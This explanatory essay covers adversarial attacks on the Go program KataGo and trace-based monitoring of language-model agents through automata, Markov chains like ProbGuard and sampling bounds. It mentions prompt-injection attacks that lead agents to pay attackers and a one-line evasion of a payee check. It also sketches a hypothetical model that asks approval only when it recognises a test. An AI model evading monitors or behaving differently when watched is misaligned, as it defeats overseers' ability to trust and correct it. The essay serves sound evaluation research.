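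In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to adapt an older adversary, which won 75% of its games against the May network with another variant of the ring. Training can evidently block a particular attack with little effort, but it does not make the network evaluate rings correctly in general.

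For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training that adversary against the improved KataGo. The adversary was the opponent in 18% of KataGo's training games. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each round's fixed adversary when it used 256 visits. The next adversary usually found another ring, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally easily. KataGo also lost some of its ordinary strength through the extra training, and the original network beat the final one in 66% of games.

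The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. All the vulnerable programs appeared to use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches top human level with 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and an adapted version won 78% at 65,536. The adaptation took about 400 GPU-days, which is a large share of the transformer's training compute because the transformer was trained for only 563. The result rules out convolution as the sole cause, but leaves open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

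Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists adversarial attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of such programs, but it cites earlier work for this, and its own experiments concern solving Go problems. It is therefore unclear whether the networks in use in 2026 still misjudge rings. Each earlier repair failed, which is a reason to expect that they do but does not prove it.

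### Existence and frequency

A single recorded game is enough to prove that KataGo can lose a ring of stones it could easily have saved, since anyone can replay the moves and check. Likewise, a single violation found by falsification proves that a simulated controller can fail, at least in the simulator, where anyone can replay it. Neither the adversary's search nor falsification measures how often the failure would happen in use.

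The adversary's 97% win rate is especially easy to misread because the adversary creates the dangerous situation in almost every game. The frequency of a failure is the probability that the situation arises multiplied by the probability that the program fails in it. If one ordinary game in 10,000 contained a ring under serious attack, and KataGo mishandled half of these, it would lose this way once in 20,000 games.

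How often KataGo fails this way also depends on who is playing. If one opponent in 100 learned the attack and succeeded nine times in ten, KataGo would lose this way in about one game in 110, even though the program itself had not changed. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. This suggests that the failure was rare at first, or at least that nobody recognised it, but an estimate of its frequency based on those earlier games became unreliable once they published the method.

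A failed search for a winning adversary gives much weaker information than a successful one. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries trained in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against their own round's KataGo. Someone who stopped there could have concluded that the defence had worked. But the final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three versions even when they used a lot of search. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor strategies.

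The same thing happened with two searches of a single program. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The final-round attacker won 59% against the same program at the same number of visits. A failed search therefore shows that one method, with a certain budget and access, found nothing. Estimating the probability that no failure exists requires further assumptions about how likely the search was to find one if it did exist.

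### Are optimised opponents realistic?

One might object that no ordinary opponent plays a million games against a frozen copy of a program while reading its network's outputs. A failure that appears only under these conditions may not matter to the program's users.

Pelrine's wins answer much of this objection. During a game he did not need the network's outputs or an exact sequence of moves, and he beat programs the adversary had not trained against. A human expert also reproduced ring attacks on the later KataGo networks and the transformer. The weakness covers a broad family of positions that a person can learn to create.

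The answer is less convincing for some other attacks. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one of them, apparently the gift attack, as hard for humans to learn because it requires more precision the more KataGo searches. Pelrine's listed win with it was against a network using a single visit.

His success also depended on the search, because he learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until the adversary found it. His wins therefore show that a person can exploit the weakness deliberately, but not that people would often run into it by accident.

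How much this matters depends on whether the system has opponents. When a program plays strangers online, some of them are likely to use a published attack. The lane-keeping car usually has no opponents, so if a search found that it leaves its lane when the markings vanish just before a bend, the engineers would still need data on real roads to know how often that happens.

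## Language-model agents summarised by automata and Markov chains

Researchers have extracted many state machines from language-model agents, but none from KataGo. Such an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, receives the result, and selects its next action. The surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools and instructions and runs the loop. Every run leaves a readable list of messages and tool calls, so traces are easy to collect.

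### From messages to an automaton

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata from twelve public datasets of traces from tasks including coding, web browsing, desktop software and customer service. They first reduce each message to a symbol, which they call an activity. For a tool call, the activity is normally the tool's name. For other messages, it is usually the sender's role and the type of content, such as "user: text". Each trace becomes a string of activities. They then arrange these strings in a prefix tree, in which two traces share a branch until they first differ.

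It then merges all points in the tree reached by the same activity. In one of the paper's examples, an agent receives a request, searches, edits, searches again and executes. The tree has a separate point for each search. Merging them gives a single "search" state, with arrows to "edit" and "execute" and an arrow back from "edit". The finished automaton therefore has one state for each activity plus a starting state, and its current state records only the latest activity in a run.

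Lastly, the program deletes every transition that occurred exactly once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Long runs rarely repeat each other. In the 2,000 traces from the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues counted 1,730 different paths. New runs can still fit the automaton because it only requires each pair of consecutive activities to have occurred somewhere in the recordings. The lane-keeping diagram permitted an hour in the "correct" state through the same splicing.

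### Replay fitness and what a random split tests

Cho and colleagues split each dataset at random, built the automaton from 80% of the traces, and replayed the other 20% through it. If a trace has *T* steps and the automaton has a matching arrow for *k* of them, the replay fitness of the trace is

*k* / *T*

and the fitness for a dataset is the average over its traces.

A classifier also predicted which runs would fail at their task. Its inputs were information about each state, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages there were and how many errors occurred, and measures of how improbable the run's transitions were. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

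| Dataset | Task | Traces | States | Replay fitness | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop software | 5,000 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
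| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.999 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 2,166 | 27 | 0.997 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.703 |

The other three datasets have no usable outcome labels, and their automata have seven to nine states.

A fitness near 1.000 says little about changed conditions, because a random split puts runs from the same tasks and tools into both parts. A regime that is absent from the recordings is absent from the test as well. (Cho and colleagues also bound the number of traces needed to find every transition, but the bound assumes that all traces come from one distribution.)

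Averaging can hide gaps even when conditions don't change. SWE-agent runs average 87 steps, so if one run in ten contained a single step with no matching arrow, fitness would be about 1 − 0.1/87 = 0.9989, which rounds to the 0.999 in the table. When Cho and colleagues added the SWE-agent traces gradually, fitness reached 0.99 after 240 traces, but rare commands kept adding new states until about the 1,200th.

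Like the completeness conditions in the Stateflow tests, perfect fitness is easy to get from a one-state automaton that accepts anything, and one of the older methods Cho and colleagues tried produced such an automaton. They therefore also tested their automata on random sequences and on real traces with the steps shuffled. On the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of the shuffled traces. They were less sensitive to omissions. The telecom automaton still accepted 39% of traces with one step deleted, and an agent that skips a safety check could leave a trace like this.

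The state counts were identical across five random splits, which Cho and colleagues present as a sign of stability. But the number of states always equals the number of activities plus one, so the counts agree whenever each training set contains every activity.

### Where the failed runs went

Replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. But nearly every test run fitted its automaton perfectly, so there were hardly any unfamiliar steps to compare with the familiar ones. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that trouble is more likely in unseen regimes.

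Cho and colleagues also built separate automata from successful and failed runs. On the customer-service datasets, the two automata had the same structure and differed only in how often the agents took each transition. On SWE-agent, the automaton for successful runs had nine states and the one for failed runs had 25. However, there were about five times as many failed runs to learn from, and the 16 extra states were rare variants of tool output. Failed runs tended to cycle through familiar states for longer.

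Most of the recorded failures therefore happened in familiar states, at least when a state is just the name of the latest activity. This is to be expected if agents spend nearly all their time in such states, and the failure rate could still be higher in unfamiliar ones.

The automata also look less useful as live alarms than the best AUROC suggests. On SWE-agent, a simple monitor raised an alarm on average a third of the way through a run. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, but so did 84.3% of all runs, so flagging every run would have been nearly as precise and would have caught every failure.

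### A refund during an outage

Two choices in the construction can remove a new regime even when the recordings contain it. In an invented example, an online shop's support agent has two tools, "look up order" and "refund". The engineers record 1,000 conversations. With the tools' replies left out for brevity, the usual sequence is

user, look up order, reply, user, refund, reply

where the agent checks the order, tells the customer what it found, and refunds the price on record once the customer agrees. In one conversation the order database was down. The look-up returned an error, and the agent immediately refunded the amount that the customer had mentioned:

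user, look up order, refund, reply

The program deletes the transition from "look up order" to "refund" because it occurred only once and "look up order" has another continuation. An engineer who reads the diagram will conclude that the agent always speaks to the customer before issuing a refund. At least two of the four steps in the conversation containing the deleted transition still match, so including that conversation in a test on all 1,000 would lower the fitness by at most 0.0005.

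Keeping the transition would help only partly. It would lead to the ordinary "refund" state, because a tool's name stands for every use of that tool, regardless of the amount or its source. If the agent had first asked the customer what the order cost during the outage, the trace would have matched the usual one step for step. Its fitness would have been 1.000 even if the customer had claimed ten times the real price.

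More recordings can restore the deleted transition, since two occurrences are enough to keep it. But they cannot distinguish the two kinds of refund unless they include the amount and its source, which the abstraction leaves out.

### Reasons for leaving details out

Cho and colleagues delete single transitions to remove one-off digressions. They point out that this never removes a state, and that it is the only step in the construction that can lower fitness on the training traces. Judging by the fitness scores, the reduction is small on average. Deleting these transitions is reasonable when the aim is to predict the next step of an ordinary run, but an auditor looking for unusual behaviour is interested in the digressions and would do better to list the deleted transitions separately.

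The argument for using tool names as symbols is that a small set gives each state many observations, which makes its probabilities reliable. RPNI, which merges states more cautiously, produced 59,510 states for SWE-agent. Most of them had too few visits, so its predictions of the next activity were worse on average than predictions based on each activity's overall frequency.

Cho and colleagues also varied the level of detail, and fitness stayed at 0.999 or above. But the levels they tried ranged from the sender's role to the tool's name. None included the arguments of a tool call, so the test does not show how much information the arguments would add. For SWE-agent, they grouped 175 raw commands into seven categories, which discards even more information.

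There is some evidence that harmful and harmless runs can be hard to tell apart by the type of tool used. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs against general rules, such as one requiring approval before a payment or a deletion. Some of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the material that an agent reads. Its traces contain no approvals, so in practice the rules fired whenever the agent used a risky type of tool. They fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs overall, and on 97.4% and 79.2% respectively for banking tasks. A payment to an attacker uses the same tool as a payment to a landlord, so the type of tool barely distinguishes them.

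When the traces recorded where the payee's details came from, rules that also used this information discriminated better. An attacker could evade a simple version of this check by planting one line of text, which worked on 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by tying the payee to the specific look-up that produced it.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

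In the customer-service tests, four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) performed the same tasks with the same tools. An automaton built from all four models' traces replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that, in these tests, the harness shapes the structure of an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. If this held generally, engineers could replace the model and keep the automaton.

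That result was almost guaranteed, because the pooled automaton contains nearly every transition that any of the four models took. It is more informative to build an automaton from one model's traces and replay another's:

| Dataset | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Retail | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Telecom | 1.000 | 0.990 |

An airline conversation has about 25 steps, so a loss of 0.038 amounts to roughly one unmatched step per conversation. Replacing the model therefore produced coverage gaps that the random split had not shown. Failures also became harder to predict, with the average AUROC falling from 0.877 within a model to 0.786 between models.

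These scores show that the four models used much the same tools in much the same order, but not that the harness matters more than the model, because only the model varied. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that separating the two influences requires at least two models, each run under the same two harnesses on the same tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) makes a similar point about studies that compare agents with different models. It also notes that harnesses differ widely, with the coding agents SWE-agent and Aider offering a model 35 tools and none, respectively.

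Research on coding agents has found that behaviour varies widely between models under the same harness. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that the use of a command that prints selected lines of a file rose from 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 57.7% for Claude Opus 5. Under a different harness, modelled on SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 used the built-in editing command heavily, while GPT-5.5 hardly used it and relied on Python scripts. The same study found that the harness also strongly influenced behaviour. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that models with equal success rates can take different paths through successive versions of the code.

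The effects of the model and the harness also interact. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that adding a planning feature made the weakest model's runs longer and the strongest models' runs shorter. There may be no general answer to whether the model or the harness matters more.

The stability that Cho and colleagues found may partly reflect their choice of symbols. The harness fixes the list of tools, and the automaton's states mostly correspond to those tools. The automaton omits the tools' arguments, so it would not show differences in how a model uses a tool.

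### States chosen by an expert

An expert can restore some of these details by defining the states directly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a monitor built this way. The expert supplies predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the agent and its surroundings, and each combination of answers is an abstract state.

In ProbGuard's main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard estimates a Markov chain by counting transitions between the resulting states in recorded runs. During operation, a model checker calculates the probability that a run from the current state will stay safe. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds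 a warning to its prompt.

The chain handles timing better than Cho and colleagues' automata because an expert can add predicates about elapsed time. The lane-keeping engineers could have added "no line for two seconds", but only if they had known it mattered.

### What smoothing repairs

A transition missing from the recordings gets a probability of zero, so the chain treats it as impossible. ProbGuard corrects this by Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers valid:

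*P*(*s′* | *s*) = (*n*(*s*, *s′*) + 1) / (*n*(*s*) + *k*(*s*))

Here *n*(*s*, *s′*) is the number of recorded transitions from *s* to *s′*, *n*(*s*) is the total number from *s*, and *k*(*s*) is the number of valid next states. Invalid transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision, keep a probability of zero.

Suppose the recordings contain 30 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove on, and three next states are valid.

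| Next state | Recorded steps | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off | 24 | 80% | 25/33 = 75.8% |
| No change | 6 | 20% | 7/33 = 21.2% |
| Robot leaves, stove still on | 0 | 0% | 1/33 = 3.0% |

Without smoothing, the chain assigns zero probability to the robot ever leaving before turning off the stove. With smoothing, that probability is (1/33) / (1 − 7/33) = 1/26, or 3.8%. Smoothing gives the unvisited transition a nonzero probability, so the monitor no longer rules out the danger.

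However, the 3.0% depends only on the number of recorded steps and the number of valid next states, not on what the robot did in those steps. For a state with no recorded steps, the formula makes every valid next state equally likely, much like one of the possible defaults for an empty cell in Mosaic.

It is also unclear whether ProbGuard's chains include abstract states that never occurred in any trace. The published algorithm excludes them, but the accompanying text refers to every combination of answers. If the chains are built as the algorithm specifies, smoothing can add missing transitions between recorded states but not missing states.

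### Why smoothing cannot supply a missing predicate

Suppose the robot behaves differently when a user interrupts its cooking to ask it to fetch a parcel, and in 80% of cases it goes to get the parcel and leaves the stove on. Nobody interrupted the robot in any of the recordings, and no predicate indicates whether a second task is waiting.

When the request comes, the robot is still in the kitchen with the stove on, so the chain gives a 3.0% chance that it will leave on the next step. Recording more uninterrupted cooking makes this estimate worse. After 3,000 such steps without a departure, the smoothed probability of leaving is 1/3,003, or about 0.03%, while the true probability after an interruption remains 80%.

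Including interruptions in the recordings would help but would not be enough. Suppose that 10 of the 30 steps followed a second request, and that the robot left in eight of them but in none of the other 20. Smoothing then estimates the probability of leaving as (8 + 1) / 33, or 27%, whether or not the robot has been interrupted. This is far too low for an interrupted robot and too high for an uninterrupted one. Smoothing only spreads probability over the states that the predicates define, so splitting the state to separate these two situations requires a new predicate.

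Wang and colleagues warn that a coarse abstraction may omit dependencies on the agent's history and bias the probabilities. They also note that their statistical guarantees do not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction.

Cho and colleagues ran ProbGuard's method on five of their own datasets and inadvertently showed how much it depends on its predicates. They had no predicates for these traces, so they used the activities as states. ProbGuard's AUROC for predicting failure ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, even with the best of 20 settings for each dataset, while their own method scored between 0.70 and 0.94. As they say, ProbGuard gets its strength from hand-written predicates, so this is not a fair test of the method as designed.

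### Warnings in simulated driving

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a household agent and on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They learned a Markov chain for each scenario from 30 traces, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires.

They also turned smoothing off for driving. A car usually stays in the same abstract state for a long time, and the chain predicts no change in over 99.9% of steps, so the guarantee for a smoothed chain would require an impractical number of traces. Without smoothing, the driving chains again give unseen transitions a probability of zero.

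The table shows how many seconds before a violation each monitor gave its first warning. REDriver is an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. The last column shows REDriver at its strictest setting.

| Requirement | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.5 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
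| Stop for red light, scenario 1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Stop for red light, scenario 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop for red light, scenario 3 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Avoid collision, scenario 1 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Avoid collision, scenario 2 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Yield in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% | Not reported |

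ProbGuard warned before every violation, but its longest warnings, including one 38.66 seconds before a collision, came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run. Those warnings are therefore of little use for predicting a collision. At the setting without false alarms, the warnings sometimes came too late to use. In one red-light scenario, the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, but the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to run a single check.

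At that setting, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios and later in three. Without a false-alarm rate for REDriver, it is hard to say which monitor did better.

### Safety and lost tasks in the household tests

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home. Wang and colleagues again recorded 30 runs per task. They compared stopping the agent with adding the predicted risk to its prompt so that it would reconsider.

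| Response to a warning | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At its strictest setting, ProbGuard cut unsafe runs by 94%, but it also cut completed tasks by 82%, leaving the agent to finish only about one task in ten. At least 87% of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. ProbGuard still did better than stopping runs at random, which should reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by about the same proportion.

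Asking the agent to reconsider was a better compromise. It reduced unsafe runs by about two-thirds and kept 80% of the completed tasks. This approach depends on the agent responding sensibly to the warning, and that response is learned behaviour that could change in unfamiliar conditions.

Wang and colleagues report no test in which conditions changed after they had learned the chain. For instance, they did not learn it from uninterrupted household tasks and then add interruptions, or replace GPT-4o-mini with another model. Their results therefore support using ProbGuard on tasks like the recorded ones. Cho and colleagues' replays between models come closer to testing under distribution shift, although the tools and tasks stayed the same.

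### Agents that recognise a test

Both lines of work rely heavily on traces from benchmarks and simulators, which would be a problem for a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model asks for approval before deleting files whenever it recognises a test, but often skips this step in ordinary use. If it recognised every test run, the test traces would contain only the careful behaviour. More test runs would not reveal the other behaviour, and a random split could still give a fitness of 1.000, because both parts would come from tests. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared test runs with real use, so their results do not show whether their agents behaved this way. An engineer could check by building an automaton from test traces and replaying traces from real use through it, with the tools and tasks matched as closely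 as possible. A drop in fitness would show a difference in behaviour, but not that the model had recognised the tests. To establish that, the engineer would have to vary the clues that a run is a test while keeping the task the same.

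## What sampling guarantees say about unseen behaviour

Even if an agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use, recordings of it can miss rare behaviour. Statistical methods can bound how much the recordings miss if they are independent draws from the same distribution as future use.

### How many traces show every transition

Cho and colleagues prove a bound for their automata. Suppose the complete automaton, built from unlimited traces, has *r* transitions, and each appears in a random trace with probability at least *p*. One trace misses a given transition with probability at most 1 − *p*, so *N* independent traces all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is less than e⁻ᵖᴺ. The probability that at least one of the *r* transitions is missing is no more than *r* times this. Setting *r*e⁻ᵖᴺ equal to an acceptable risk δ gives

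*N* = (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ)

For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues use *r* = 51, *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives about 693 traces. Lowering *p* to 0.0001 raises this to about 69,300.

The value of *r* matters little because it is inside a logarithm. SWE-agent's automaton has 25 states and 24 activities, so it can have at most 600 transitions, and even *r* = 600 would only raise the requirement to 939 traces. The value of *p* matters a great deal, but we cannot reliably estimate it from the traces, because it depends on the rarest transition of all, not the rarest one recorded, and that transition may not have occurred yet. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 693 traces will miss it 99.3% of the time, so a transition's absence from the recordings does not show that it is impossible.

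The assumed minimum transition probability of 0.01 appears too high for the SWE-agent data. Cho and colleagues think the bound on the number of traces needed is conservative because the automaton settled well before the training traces ran out, but new states were still appearing at around the 1,200th trace. If every transition had a probability of at least 0.01, the chance that any of the 51 was still missing by then would be about 0.03%. A minimum of 1 in 1,200 would raise the requirement to about 8,300 traces, four times as many as the dataset contains.

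Most transitions must also occur at least twice to stay in the automata, because the program deletes those that occur only once. If no trace takes the same transition more than once, this raises the requirement at *p* = 0.01 from 693 traces to about 920. Real traces are not fully independent, and Cho and colleagues found that this increases the number needed by about 11% on average.

### The Good–Turing estimate

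An engineer may not need to see every transition, and may only want to know how often the next run will do something new. This is the missing mass, the total probability, under the sampling distribution, of everything not yet observed. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of it that he credited to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ *f*₁/*n*

A reasonable estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds of item that occurred exactly once. If we remove one observation and its kind doesn't appear among the rest, that observation would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. This is true of exactly *f*₁ of the *n* observations.

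Suppose the online shop's engineers pick one step at random from each of 1,000 independent conversations and note which transition it took. Six transitions occur once, four occur twice and the rest occur more often. The estimated missing mass is 6/1,000, or 0.6%, and calculating it requires no assumption about *p*. However, the 0.6% could belong to one missing transition or to thousands of extremely rare ones, and the estimate doesn't show what they are or how much harm they could do.

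Deleting transitions that occurred once, as Cho and colleagues do, removes the data this estimate uses. An engineer who had only the finished diagram and its counts would find almost no transitions with a count of one and would put the missing mass near zero, even though the deletion had increased it. Good's method also estimates the total probability of the transitions seen exactly once, as 2*f*₂/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of distinct transitions seen twice. In the example this is 0.8%, so the diagram would lack transitions with a total probability of about 1.4%, counting those never seen.

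The estimate also depends on which items count as the same kind, so it leaves out any unusual refund that the automaton labels simply "refund".

### The rule of three

When *f*₁ is zero, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic for any finite sample. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its probability is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The chance that an event with probability *p* never occurs in *n* trials is about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% when *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

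For example, suppose the engineers finish an automaton, record 693 new traces, and find that every step has a matching arrow. The probability that another trace will contain an unmatched step is then at most 3/693, or 0.43%. The traces have to be new because an automaton with no deletions always fits the traces that produced it. Unlike the bound of Cho and colleagues, this result doesn't require a value for *p*, but any number of transitions could still be missing as long as they are rare in total.

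Under this rule, thirty clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and limiting the rate to one in a million requires three million clean runs.

### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have a similar problem when a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on huge numbers of generated inputs, has found no bugs. Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applies a method from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. Böhme treats inputs as the insects and the tested program's behaviours, such as the branches of code an input runs, as the species.

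Suppose that after a million random inputs, 20 branches have each been reached by exactly one input. The chance that the next input reaches a new branch is then at most about 20 in a million. This also limits the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input exposes a bug, but only for bugs in code that no input has reached. The limit doesn't cover a bug that needs an unusual value in a branch already reached, because an input can trigger that bug without reaching a new branch.

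Many fuzzers do not draw their inputs independently. The widely used fuzzer AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them further, much as DeepCruiser does with speech recordings. This adaptive sampling biases the estimate. If input number 900,000 gets past a password check, the branches behind the check become easy to reach, but the counts still come mostly from the period when they were almost unreachable, so the estimate is too low. Altered copies of the same input also tend to repeat each other's behaviour, which reduces the number of branches with a count of one even if most of the program remains unexplored.

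Böhme reported that the estimators performed well in a preliminary study even for AFL, so the bias may often be tolerable. But even an accurate estimate would apply to the fuzzer's inputs, and users may supply quite different ones. To estimate risk in actual use, a tester has to stop adapting and draw a fresh sample from a fixed distribution that resembles that use.

### A PAC guarantee for a Markov chain

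The guarantee for ProbGuard, the monitor that predicts whether an agent will stay safe, uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") analysis. Let *P* be the true probability that a run stays safe and *P̂* the probability calculated from the learned Markov chain. Wang and colleagues call the chain PAC-correct if

Pr(|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the error they are willing to accept and δ is the chance that an unlucky set of training traces produces a larger one. Their program is meant to keep collecting traces until every state has enough visits. The required number grows with 1/ε² and with the square of a conditioning number *B*, which measures how far small errors in single steps can build up into errors about whole runs.

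For the household tasks, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, *B* ranged from 1 to 481, and Wang and colleagues report that 530 to 100,000 traces are required. The upper figure looks too low, because at *B* = 481 their formula requires more than ten million visits to each state. With 100,000 traces, each state would have to be visited over 100 times per trace on average.

For driving, where *B* was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, Wang and colleagues turned to a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property that the monitor checks and needs 185 to 1,016 traces. The lower figure is also the number of runs that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, requires for estimating any single probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence:

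ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln 40 / 0.02 ≈ 184.4

An error of 0.1 is large for a safety monitor, because a chain that reported no danger would count as correct even if one run in ten ended badly. The same formula requires about 1.8 million runs to reduce ε to 0.001. The rule of three needs just 3,000 runs to bound the failure rate below 0.1%, but only if none of them fails.

The guarantee requires predicates good enough for a Markov chain to describe the agent, and it also requires training traces from the distribution of interest. By default the algorithm draws the agent's inputs uniformly, which is unlikely to match what users ask for. Wang and colleagues note that engineers can change the input distribution if they know the real one.

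### Sampling every part of a state space

Sampling the whole state space, instead of recording ordinary runs, can support a stronger guarantee. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, divide a bounded range of states into small boxes. For each box and each control input, they start the system from random points in the box, apply random disturbances, and record where it is a moment later. They then fit a limit on how far a run can end from an undisturbed run that started at the box's centre:

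distance between endpoints ≤ θ₁ × (distance between starting points) + θ₂

They choose the smallest θ₁ and θ₂ that fit all the samples with a safety margin, and draw an arrow to every box that the region touches. The margin covers the points between the samples. Its size depends on the system's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a small difference in the starting point or the disturbance can grow in one step. If that constant is right, no point can behave very differently from its sampled neighbours.

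With a chosen confidence, such as 99%, the finished abstraction includes everything the system can do anywhere in the range. If the researchers repeated the procedure many times, at most 1% of the abstractions would leave out some of this behaviour. Ordinary recordings cannot establish such a guarantee, but the procedure takes many runs. A voltage converter with two state variables needed 40,000 boxes, two inputs and 1,807 samples for each combination, or about 145 million short runs. A power network reduced to three variables needed about 15 billion and took more than three days of computing. A variant that started with large boxes and refined them took 50 minutes, but no version of the procedure could cover a hidden vector with thousands of dimensions.

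Kazemi and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that has a PAC guarantee, so it may be wrong on a small part of the state space. Each method calculated the states from which a controller could keep the power network's frequency within limits. The earlier method approved 1,079 states, or 0.44% of its total, that a calculation from the network's equations had not approved. In one of them, the controller chose an action it had calculated to be safe, but the action led out of the calculation's safe region when both disturbances were at their maximum. Random samples seldom contain both maxima at once, which probably explains the error. The new method approved none of these states, but it also rejected 8.8% of the states that the equations showed to be safe.

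The method requires a system that testers can start in any state, and known limits on the states and disturbances. It also requires the Lipschitz constant, which Kazemi and colleagues estimate from samples. They acknowledge that this estimate reaches the true value only with unlimited data. The lane-keeping controller, for example, can give very different steering commands after 1.99 and 2.01 seconds without lane lines. If the samples miss that jump, the estimated constant will be too small, and so will the safety margin.

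### An average over one distribution

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound for a neural network that learns to group states in which a good policy acts alike. The proof first appeared in *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020), by Asadi and colleagues. It compares the action probabilities of the optimal policy with those of a policy that sees only the abstract state. It adds up the differences over all actions and averages the total over a distribution of states ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

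average difference ≤ Δ/2 + 2√2 Rad(Φ) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/*n*)

Here Δ is the error on the training data and *n* is the number of training examples. Rad(Φ), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the abstractions the network could learn can fit random noise. A very flexible network has a high value, so a good fit to its training data is weaker evidence that it will do well on new states. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.024, on a scale where complete disagreement is 2.

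The bound covers states that never occurred in training, as long as they come from the same ρ. Abel calls this a "friendly assumption" and points out that no fixed ρ is likely to exist while an agent is still learning, because its changing behaviour determines which states it visits.

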